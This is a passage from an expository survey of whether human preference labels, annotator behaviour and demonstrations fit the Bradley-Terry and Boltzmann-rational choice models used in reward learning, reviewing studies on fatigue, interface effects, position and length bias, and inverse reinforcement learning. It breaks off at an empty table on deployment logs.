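Seeing a second answer can change how a model judges the first. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a judge model had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it saw both together, but in 9% when it scored each separately. The judge seems to give small differences in style more weight when it compares answers side by side.

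Neither result can replace a test on people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models each person's answers to over 500 questions and had them predict that person's answers to new ones. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between predicted and actual answers was only 0.20, and the models tended to be more rational than the people they imitated. If AI judges are also more consistent than human annotators, the judges' choices could understate human context effects.

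### Human menus in PRISM

PRISM provides some human evidence because its software chose the models for each opening menu at random. Bakshi and colleagues took 7,990 of these menus, rated by 1,396 people, and treated the highest-rated reply as the person's choice. They then compared how often an unrelated model beat a given model when the menu also included a model related to the given one, and when it did not.

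| Relation between the two models | Pairs of models | Shift in log-odds towards the outsider (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 2 | 0.17 (−0.06 to 0.39) |
| Sizes in one generation | 6 | −0.03 (−0.19 to 0.11) |
| Same lab, other generation | 6 | 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16) |

The shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). A shift of that size would move an even contest between the outsider and one of the two Claude models to about 60–40. Ties don't explain it, because leaving out all menus with a tied top rating raised it to 0.50. But one clear result among 14 pairs of models could be partly luck. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so nobody can repeat the comparison within prompts the way Bakshi and colleagues did for the AI judges.

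The ratings support the idea behind the similarity effect more firmly. After adjusting for each model's average rating and spread, the ratings of two versions on the same screen had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. A person who liked one version's reply more than usual tended to like the other's too. If people pick the reply they rate highest, correlations of this size would produce a shift of about 0.20 for versions, close to the 0.17 in the table. A random utility model with correlated noise is therefore enough to explain these choices. None of the three groups of related models shows a clear shift toward an attraction effect.

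## Whether fatigue, order and interface change the labels

Annotators usually judge many pairs of answers in one sitting, using a particular interface and question wording. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing one answer over the other depend only on the two answers, so the fiftieth label of the day should follow the same formula as the first.

### Growing noise and changing tastes

Transport researchers ran into this problem early, because their surveys ask each person to make a series of hypothetical choices, for example between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one. Fatigue could affect these choices in two ways. It could add noise, which lowers the scale parameter and pulls every choice towards 50–50:

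log-odds on choice t = μₜ × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...)

Here μₜ is the scale on a person's t-th choice, the b's are taste weights and the x's are differences between the two options. Fatigue could also change what people want:

log-odds on choice t = b₁ₜx₁ + b₂ₜx₂ + ...

If fatigue only makes the labels noisier, the majority still prefers the same option, and one number for the noise level at each stage of the session corrects the problem. But an annotator might also start to favour short answers after an hour, and no correction for noise would recover the earlier preference.

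Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, reported that people's choices became much noisier as they made more of them. In their data, 234 travellers in the Netherlands each made about 13 choices between train services that differed in fare, time, transfers and comfort. Relative to the second and third choices, the scale (lower means noisier) was 0.76 on the fourth and fifth, 0.57 on the tenth and eleventh, and 0.33 on the twelfth and thirteenth. With a drop that large, an option that 88% of people would choose near the start would be chosen by only 66% on the twelfth choice.

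Tastes seemed to hold steady, though the data don't rule out some change. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders in the model that ignored fatigue and 11.24 in the one that allowed for it. When Bradley and Daly also let all four taste weights change from choice to choice, the log-likelihood rose by 33 for 45 extra parameters, which they call insignificant. By the usual test, however, the improvement is just significant at the 5% level, because twice the gain is 66 and the threshold is about 62.

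The journal version, *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994), became the standard reference for the claim that long surveys tire people. Daly later re-examined that claim with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012). *Not bored yet* analyzed five surveys that showed each person the choices in random order, so later choices were no harder than earlier ones. The table gives results for four of them.

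| Survey | Choices per person | Scale on the last choice (first choice = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, three samples | 8 | 1.00, 1.17 and 1.23 |
| British rail travel | 15 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | up to 8 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.34 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 1.09 |

A scale above 1 means that people chose more consistently at the end than at the beginning. Only the two increases for Atlanta are statistically clear, but no survey shows a steady decline, including the fifth, which came from another Australian city. Mixed logit models showed no sign of fatigue either.

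The Danish non-commuters are the exception, apparently because of their first choice. They picked the left-hand option so often there that travel time had no significant effect. This made the first choice easy to predict, so the later ones looked noisy by comparison.

Hess and colleagues found more evidence of changing tastes. Letting the taste weights differ from one choice to the next improved the fit significantly in every sample except the first Atlanta sample. Most of the changes followed no trend, but the British travellers became more sensitive, by different amounts, to time, cost and safety as they went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning what they wanted, which resembles the idea that people construct preferences while answering.

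They also suggest why Bradley and Daly's result was so different. The Dutch survey may have been unusually boring, because it kept reusing the same nine train services until the software could infer the person's full ranking. The stopping rule could also have exaggerated the effect at the end, because only people whose rankings took longer to work out made the last few choices. But it can't explain the decline before the tenth choice, when nearly everyone was still answering.

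Neither result transfers easily to annotators. The longest of Hess and colleagues' surveys had 16 choices, each between a few short rows of numbers, while an annotator may read pairs of long answers all day. They review an earlier study with 96 choices per person, in which consistency rose and then fell. In another, response quality declined as the survey went on for people who took it online but not for those who took it by mail.

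If noise does grow with fatigue, its effect on a reward model depends on the order in which annotators label the pairs. Fatigue shrinks the score gaps on all topics alike when each annotator sees the pairs in random order. But if everyone labels the medical prompts last, for example, the gaps between medical answers shrink most, and the reward model's scores understate how strongly annotators prefer one medical answer to another.

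### Noise within a ranking

Noise can also grow within a single task. Bradley and Daly studied about 300 Stockholm bus commuters who each ranked nine options. They treated each ranking as eight successive choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Across three experiments, the scale on the second choice was 54% to 73% of the scale on the first, and the scale on the last was 19% to 24% of it.

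Assuming equal noise throughout also distorted the estimates of the commuters' tastes. Under that assumption, avoiding a change of bus seemed worth about as much as a 20% shorter trip. When the model let noise vary, it seemed worth more than twice as much. Simulated rankings with constant noise showed no decline in scale, but the simulation gave everyone the same tastes, so differences between people may have contributed to the decline in the real data.

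Bradley and Daly recommend using only the first three or four places of a ranking. A developer who breaks a ranking of nine chatbot answers into 36 pairs uses all nine places, and gives the order of the two worst answers as much weight as the order of the two best.

### Session effects in text annotation

The closest evidence from AI training data comes from people who label text as hateful or offensive. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes a 2024 study with Stephanie Eckman and other survey researchers. They found that annotators became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they labelled more statements in a session. The trend was statistically significant but small.

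A change in standards is a more plausible explanation for the decline in "hateful" labels than random guessing. Someone who has read forty insults may find the next one mild. Guessing would have pushed the share of "hateful" labels up towards 50%, since annotators in related experiments called fewer than half of the tweets hateful. Annotators may also have settled on "no" as the easier answer. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, list two further order effects from survey research, in which a judgment moves either towards the previous item or away from it. They recommend giving each annotator the items in a different random order.

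A change in standards should matter less for comparisons. If an annotator becomes harder to shock, they judge both answers in a pair more leniently, so the change largely cancels out. Arena's voters seem to have behaved this way, since they rejected both answers more often over time without changing how often they picked the stronger chatbot. Comparisons would become less reliable if tired annotators changed their criteria, for example by checking fewer facts and relying more on layout.

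None of these studies measured fatigue in people comparing chatbot answers. Distressing material might also shift annotators' preferences in a shared direction, which averaging would not remove. Researchers proposed an audit for such shifts in 2026, but there is no evidence yet that they occur. A developer could run a basic test for changes over a session by randomizing the order of the pairs, recording each label's position, and fitting a separate scale for early and late labels. To detect a change in tastes, the developer would also have to let the effects of length, formatting and factual errors differ between early and late labels.

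### Ratings against comparisons

The interface also determines whether people rate answers or compare them. Developers often prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset. Each pair went to two of 33 graduate students, who rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers or declared no preference.

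The researchers turned the ratings into preferences by checking which answer had the higher rating.

| | Two people, from ratings | Two people, from comparisons | One person, ratings against comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% | 12% |
| Kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the remaining cases, one judgment favoured an answer and the other was a tie. Comparisons produced slightly more exact agreement but also more outright conflict, so neither format was clearly more reliable.

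More surprisingly, the last column shows that a student's rating and comparison match only about as often as two different students' comparisons do, although they conflict less often. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. Their experiment can't establish this, because no student used the same format twice. Some of the 12% who reversed their preference might have done so even if the format had stayed the same.

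*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) suggests that the format could change what annotators notice. Its human annotators also gave ratings and rankings that sometimes conflicted, and they explained their judgments. When ranking, they wrote about differences between the answers, and in one case rejected an answer for being "a bit unnatural". Their explanations for ratings mainly described what was good about each answer. For short, straightforward answers, the explanations in the two formats were similar. A side-by-side display may draw attention to small flaws that annotators would overlook in a single answer, much as it did for the AI judge that Tripathi and colleagues tested.

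Ratings also depend on how lenient the annotator is, a problem that Dsouza and Kovatchev's method avoids. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. If a lenient person rates one image and a strict person another, the first image may score higher for that reason alone. Comparing two ratings by the same person removes the difference in leniency. In that study, annotators' rankings agreed better with the group's when they were based on comparisons (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they were based on ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

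Smaller changes to a form can also affect the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled tweets. They marked 41.3% as hate speech when the questions about hate speech and offensive language shared a screen. With the questions on separate screens, they marked 46.6% as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Eckman and colleagues report a later experiment with five screen designs, in which the share of offensive labels ranged from 52% to 59% and the share of hateful ones from 27% to 34%. The choice of design changed the accuracy of models trained on the labels by only two or three percentage points.

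Extra work can also discourage an answer. In another of Beck's experiments, annotators checked labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer labels when they had to supply the right value for each error they reported. A preference form that requires a written reason for "much better" but not for "slightly better" might similarly discourage annotators from reporting strong preferences.

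### Position, length and formatting

Position on the screen is a direct problem for the Bradley-Terry model, because the same two answers can get different odds when they swap places. A preference for the left-hand side adds a constant c to the log-odds of whichever answer appears there:

log-odds that the left answer wins = s(left) − s(right) + c

Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, with no preference in the rest. The researchers attribute the difference to quality rather than position, because when the students rated the answers separately, 23% of the first answers received the top score, against 16% of the second. Random placement would have made it easier to tell quality from position, because the better answer would have appeared in each position equally often.

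Random placement stops a position effect from favouring any one answer, but the effect still shrinks the estimated score gaps. Suppose A is one point better than B, so it should win 73% of the time. If being on the left is worth half a point, A wins 82% of the time on the left and 62% on the right, or 72% overall, which is a negligible loss. If inattentive annotators make the left worth two points, A's overall share falls to 61%. A term for position, like the one in Arena's fit, can correct for this when the effect is equally strong for all annotators.

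If annotators like long answers with headings, their labels may still fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, because a reward model can add a bonus for length and headings to each answer's score. The formula then describes the choices correctly, but the scores reward something the developer may not want.

Arena's terms for length and formatting, known as style control, try to separate style from the rest of a chatbot's appeal. In simplified form, the fit becomes

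log-odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j) + γ × (difference in length) + δ × (difference in formatting)

where the differences are between the two answers in that particular vote. Because the same two chatbots write answers of different lengths to different prompts, the fit can estimate γ and δ separately from the chatbots' scores. Suppose a chatbot beats an equally good rival 57% of the time only because its answers are longer. The length term then accounts for the whole log-odds of 0.3, and the two chatbots get the same score.

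This correction depends on what else changes with length. One answer may be longer than the other because it includes a safety warning. If voters reward the warning, γ includes part of its value, and style control then lowers the scores of thorough chatbots. The opposite error is also possible, because a friendly tone still counts towards a chatbot's score if the fit has no term for it. Arena's votes alone can't show how much of γ reflects a taste for length itself. To measure that, researchers would have to lengthen some answers without adding content and show voters either version at random.

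### Changing people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the interface to try to make people's choices fit a given preference model, rather than look for a different model. Most researchers treat the interface's influence as an error to remove.

The study used a delivery game like the one in which Knox and colleagues had compared summed reward with regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Participants first learned how the game awards points, then compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle's route. A control group was not steered towards either formula, and the other groups each got one of three interventions.

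The first experiment displayed either total points or regret beside each clip, without telling people to use it. A real developer couldn't do this, because calculating either number requires the reward function they are trying to learn from the labels. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and then had them label 50 new pairs. The third changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the summed-reward group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

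The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target formula ranks higher. The last four rows come from the rewording and a follow-up in which people learned the rule in the delivery game, then labelled clips from an unfamiliar space game.

| Intervention | Target formula | People in target and control groups | Control group | Target group | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Summed reward | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | +26.7 |
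| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | +19.9 |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | +21.8 |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | +6.6 |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | +26.3 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 |
| Rewording the question | Summed reward | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | +10.4 |
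| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 |

Showing people the quantity and training them in the same game each worked for both regret and summed reward. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for summed reward. One reason for the weaker results with regret is that the control groups already followed it fairly closely in most of the experiments, which left less room for improvement. In the new game, people trained in regret also found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the answer than those trained in summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired them.

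Some of these results are less certain than the reported significance tests indicate, because the groups were small. The tests assume that each choice is independent, but in most experiments nine or ten people made all of a group's choices. One person with an unusual approach could shift a group's figure by several points.

Rewording can also push people in an unintended direction. In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision can have a bad result. They then asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third formula, which measures how much a clip improved the vehicle's prospects, including any luck. Agreement with that formula rose from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could be chance, while the choices became significantly easier to predict from regret. With the question designed to encourage regret,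 agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this too could be chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also inferred reward functions from the labels and had a simulated driver follow those functions. For each formula, they used it to interpret labels both from people steered towards it and from a control group. The steered group's labels usually led to near-optimal driving more often. The clearest exception was training in summed reward. People followed that rule, but their labels led to poor driving.

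The researchers trace this mainly to the clips. When two clips both last three steps, adding a point to the reward for every step adds three points to each total, so the comparison doesn't change. The labels then can't show whether each extra step earns or loses points, and a driver who believes that steps earn points has no reason to reach the destination. Adding 50 artificial comparisons, in which one clip reached the destination early, improved the results considerably. Even labels that follow the assumed formula can therefore be uninformative if the developer chooses the wrong pairs of clips.

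On one reading, these experiments show that an interface can fix a poor fit. The participants all learned the same point system, so the interventions changed how they used it to choose rather than what they were supposed to value. "Which do you prefer?" leaves people to decide whether they are judging the result or the decision. A more specific question gives every label the same meaning, so a developer can choose the formula that matches that meaning. The better driving supports this reading because it shows that the labels contained more information about the point system.

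The other reading is that the interface can produce a good fit that is weak evidence of people's preferences. After training, the researchers asked the summed-reward group "which path has the highest score so far?" instead of a question about preference, and recorded the answer as their preference. When asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, these participants averaged only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. In the new game, people followed the summed-reward rule in 86% of their choices but rated their agreement with it at 4.8.

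Both readings can be right, because they concern different uses of the labels. In the delivery game, the researchers had set the true rewards and could check whether the inferred ones led to good driving. A developer who trains annotators to apply a written standard for helpfulness has no such check. If Bradley-Terry fits their labels well, the annotators may be applying the standard consistently, whether or not they or the eventual users agree with it. Telling annotators what the labels are for can also lead them to override their own judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people sometimes did this when they believed that their answers would train an AI, because they wanted to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

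The experiments also barely test the Bradley-Terry curve. The interventions changed which quantity people compared, not how steeply their choices depended on it, so they don't show that training would remove the departures from the product rule in Arena's votes. For AI feedback, rewording the question could matter most when annotators judge part of a longer task, where summed reward and regret can give different rankings. For example, annotators could give different labels when asked whether a coding agent made good decisions than when asked whether its last ten steps had good results.

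## Whether demonstrations fit the noisy-optimizer model

People in the delivery game compared clips of a vehicle's route. They could instead have driven the vehicle themselves, and the developer could have inferred their goals from their routes. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, which treats people as noisy optimizers who tend to do what best serves their goals but sometimes make mistakes.

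### From a route to a reward

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that has to learn from a demonstration whether it may cross a lawn. A person can reach the goal along a pavement or by an equally short path over the grass. Suppose that crossing the grass costs either nothing or 2 points, and that both are equally likely beforehand. Each route's probability is proportional to exp(β × its reward), so if the grass costs nothing, the person takes each route half the time. If it costs 2 points and β = 1, they take the pavement 88% of the time. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the route to the reward:

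P(reward, given the route) is proportional to P(route, given the reward) × P(reward beforehand).

If the person takes the pavement, the probability that the grass is costly rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50), or 64%. If they cross the grass, it falls to 19%.

Researchers usually describe β as the person's rationality. In practice, its value reflects everything that makes behaviour differ from the best course of action, including haste, clumsy controls and goals missing from the reward function. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier studies often left β at 1 or used one value for every kind of feedback.

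The value of β matters when somebody makes a mistake. At β = 5, seeing a person walk across the grass once lowers the robot's estimate of the probability that grass should be avoided to about 1 in 11,000. If the person just wasn't paying attention, the robot will still confidently cross the lawn. Setting β too low is safer because it only makes the robot learn more slowly. Some researchers use more than one value of β. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets it vary with the situation, and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one value for how well people choose a plan and another for how well they carry it out.

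### Near-duplicate routes

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, whereas a comparison offers only two options. Most of the things the person could have done are slight variations on one another, so Debreu's objection about the two buses is a more serious problem for demonstrations than for comparisons.

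Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good. The model predicts that half of people go left. If the researcher adds two more routes on the right that differ from the first by a step or so, all four have the same reward. The prediction for the left then falls to 25%, even though the left-hand route hasn't changed. Real movement allows unlimited variations, so the prediction depends on how many the researcher happens to include.

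Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each route's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(route) is proportional to exp(R(route)) / (sum of the route's similarity to every route, including itself).

Similarity runs from 0 for unrelated routes to 1 for identical ones. If the three right-hand routes are practically identical, each gets a third of its former weight, and the left route's probability returns to 50%. If their similarity is 0.5, each gets half its former weight, and the left route's probability is 40%. Bobu and colleagues calculate similarity from features of the routes, such as their distance from an obstacle, so the researcher must guess which features make two routes seem alike to people.

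They tested the correction on 77 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who each picked a route from a picture of a grid. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. A third, plainly worse route served as an attention check. The other group saw the same routes plus two more on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left and the corrected model predicted 47.5%, while 41% actually did.

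That is much closer to the corrected model, but the second group had only 37 people. Bobu and colleagues report a significant difference from the Boltzmann prediction of 23%, but their test treats that prediction as exact. It comes from the choices of 40 people, and a test that allows for sampling error in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08. The task was also more like choosing from a small menu than giving a demonstration, because people picked from pre-drawn routes.

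In a second study, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Nobody knew each person's exact reward function, so Bobu and colleagues measured whether the inferred reward stayed the same when they drew a different random sample of alternative movements. With one demonstration at a time and up to 100 alternatives, the correction made the results more consistent in the laptop task. The table task showed a similar pattern, but the body task did not. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the uncorrected model was more consistent. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so it can't show which model recovers people's goals better.

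### Errors that people repeat

The Boltzmann model also assumes that each mistake is independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row when a shorter one is available. If the model gives the longer route a 12% chance on any one day, the chance of four in a row is about 1 in 5,000. Yet as long as the reward stays fixed, the model still gives the longer route a 12% chance on the fifth day, because its formula doesn't include the person's past choices.

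Laidlaw and Dragan propose that people choose a whole way of behaving, called a policy, instead of a separate action each time:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy).

Good policies are still more likely than bad ones. But "always take the longer route" is now one of the possible policies, and it becomes more probable each day the person takes that route.

Laidlaw and Dragan compared the Boltzmann model and the policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchens, and each game lasted about three minutes. The models had to predict each player's next move from everything that had happened so far in the game. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate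 other people's recorded games, although it had seen no human play beforehand. In the examples they show, a player returns to the same position several times and makes the same poor move, while the Boltzmann model keeps predicting the better one.

This is strong evidence that people's errors are not independent, but weaker evidence about how badly a well-tuned Boltzmann model would do. Laidlaw and Dragan chose β = 10 so that the simulated players would score points, not to match people's behavior. At β = 0 the model is the same as random guessing, so some lower value might have predicted a little better, though no value would let the model learn from a player's habits.

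The researchers also supplied the reward, which was the game's score, instead of inferring it. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover an unknown one. Inverse reinforcement learning would treat a habit like the commuter's as four separate pieces of evidence that the person likes the longer route, and infer that they do. That may be true, but the choices alone can't show whether the person likes the scenery or is acting out of habit.

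### A separate β for demonstrations

Only the product of β and reward can be inferred from behaviour, so Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward and then estimated β by maximum likelihood.

Seven participants steered a marker across a grid of coloured tiles. Each colour was worth a stated number of points, and reaching the goal earned 250 more. For each of five reward functions, every participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons between two finished routes. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the player didn't press a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

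The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions, then used the person's feedback to try to infer the fifth. They compared the results with those from assuming β = 1.

| Feedback | Effect of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better inference | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| The system picks which kind to ask for | Much better inference | 0.0001 |

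Fitting β made little difference to comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the system could choose which type of feedback to request, because a wrong β both distorts what the system learns from an answer and leads it to request demonstrations from someone who can barely control the marker. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when people are equally rational at both. A clumsy person choosing from every possible route will often pick one that reveals little about their goals, but a well-chosen pair excludes such routes.

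The study tested only seven people on a deliberately awkward game, so it can't show what β should be in other settings. It does show that using a β estimated from one kind of feedback to model another is risky. Thomas and colleagues found a similar problem when they moved from students to online workers. The calibration also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal as carefully as their own.

Fitting β can't correct every kind of error. It improved the inferred rewards when simulated demonstrators cared too little about the future, but not when they overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

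### People who demonstrate in order to teach

People may also act differently because they know somebody is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues found this in two experiments in *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016). Milli and Dragan reanalyzed the second experiment, which had 60 participants from Mechanical Turk.

The participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned a bonus only for their own points. The others knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn a bonus for that person's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. This behaviour shows a learner which colours are safe, but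 the noisy-optimizer model gives no reason for it.

A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching makes a worse mistake than one that wrongly assumes they are not. In the lawn example, a teacher who wants to show that the grass is fine will always cross it, so a robot that expects teaching treats a walk along the pavement as proof that the grass is costly. But a person who is only trying to reach the goal takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is fine, and the robot then becomes certain of something false. By contrast, a robot that reads a teacher literally ends up 64% sure of something it could have known for certain. Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in general under their assumptions, and the participants' routes confirmed it.

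Unexpectedly, the literal reading did slightly better even for the teachers, though that difference could be due to chance. One reason is that not all of them taught, since the teaching model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. But in simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching still inferred the right reward 90% of the time and beat the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified. Ho and colleagues likewise found that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which reads people literally, learned more from people who were teaching.

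### Predicting people and inferring their goals

Milli and Dragan then tried a model in which each teacher's actions came from the teaching model half the time and from the literal model the other half. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the rewards inferred with it were no more accurate.

They give an example of how a better predictor can even be worse at inference. Suppose people with goal 1 take route X two-thirds of the time and route Y one-third, while people with goal 2 take Y one-third of the time and Z two-thirds. Twice as many people have goal 2, but the robot assumes that the goals are equally common. With a perfect model of behaviour, it calculates a 50% chance that someone on route Y has goal 2, when the right figure is two-thirds. With a worse model, in which people with goal 2 take Y two-thirds of the time, it gets the right figure because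 the error about behaviour happens to cancel the error about how common the goals are.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and inference in richer tasks. The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road within 30 seconds and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method combines several planners that use the same reward but plan different distances ahead, and it weights them according to the situation.

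| Method | Next action predicted, road crossing | Next action predicted, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 55% | 63% |
| One limited planning distance | 61% | 65% |
| Planning distance that varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 69% | 79% |

All the figures are for road layouts or traffic scenarios that the researchers kept out of training. Limited foresight clearly describes people better than the standard assumption does. But the rewards inferred by the standard and the new method had an average correlation of 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway, nearly as high as the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Either method would therefore have given much the same answer about what the participants valued. This agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, since nobody knows what each person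 was trying to achieve.

Other errors can change the inferred reward, and some make the reward easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person stays away from a hole whichever of two prizes they prefer, so an observer can't tell from their route which one they want. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for their preferred prize, which shows the observer their preference.

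If no single theory of error is reliable, a developer might try to learn people's errors from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this only with simulated demonstrators. The 12 kinds included short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted demonstrators, each with and without random noise. The score is the share of the available reward that a planner collects when it follows the inferred reward function.

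| Assumption about the simulated demonstrators | Average score |
|---|---|
| They are optimal | 67.0% |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from data, with nothing known about their rewards | 86.4% |
| Learned from data, with known rewards for most tasks | 89.5% |

The method that was given none of the rewards worked only because it started from the assumption that behaviour was near-optimal. Without that assumption, it scored 2.6%, because the data alone can't separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Each experiment also used 8,000 demonstrations, all from the same kind of demonstrator facing similar tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on people. Researchers still rely on simulated demonstrators. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, uses Boltzmann-rational ones to establish how much demonstrations should vary when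 a person cares about a given feature.

### Written demonstrations

The people in these studies steered, walked or picked routes, but the demonstrations that developers collect for chatbots are mostly written answers. Developers use these answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the language model to make each word of the answer as probable as possible, given the prompt and the words before it. This is imitation, as in the last row of Kim and colleagues' table, so it needs no choice model.

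Imitation copies the writers' mistakes along with their skills. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, consider the need for near-optimal examples the main limitation of learning from demonstrations, whether by imitation or by inferring a reward. But imitation doesn't use a model of human choice, so a false model can't harm it.

That changes once a developer infers a reward from the text, for example to score answers that the writers never wrote. If the reward can be any function of the text, the Boltzmann formula fits every possible set of answers, because the developer can set β times the reward equal to the logarithm of each answer's probability. Laidlaw and Dragan make the same point about behaviour in general, noting that with a flexible enough reward, inference becomes equivalent to imitation. The formula is testable only if the developer restricts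 the reward, for example to a weighted sum of accuracy, length and politeness.

The near-duplicate problem then returns on a much larger scale. Suppose writers give a short answer half the time and a long one half the time. The short answer has two places where either of two words would do, so it has 4 versions, and the long answer has ten such places, so it has 1,024. Each short version appears 12.5% of the time, and each long version about 0.05%. At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a short version a reward 5.5 points higher than a long one, although the writers like both answers equally. Bobu and colleagues' correction would remove the difference if the developer could tell which texts are versions of the same answer.

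Writers for AI projects also know that they are teaching, and usually follow written instructions. Someone who normally answers in two lines may write five paragraphs because the guidelines ask for detail. A reward inferred from those paragraphs would reflect the guidelines more than the writer's taste. A writer who opens 300 answers with the same greeting may have only one habit, but under the Boltzmann formula each use would count as a separate choice in favour of that greeting.

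A developer can also implicitly apply a choice model to demonstrations by pairing each human-written answer with one from the language model and recording the human's as the winner. Bradley-Terry training then treats this as a preference label, though no one has compared the two answers. If the language model's answer was better, the label is wrong, and the reward model learns to score answers higher for whatever distinguishes human writing from the language model's, including people's typing errors.

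## Whether choice models fit feedback from deployed chatbots

Most chatbot users read an answer and then use it, ask again or leave, without ever writing a demonstration or labelling a pair of answers. Companies' deployment logs record far more of this behaviour than any annotation project could pay for, and the users care about the result because the task is their own. But a choice model requires data on the set of options each person chose from, which logs seldom contain.

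### What the user was choosing between

| Logged action | What the user was choosing between | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
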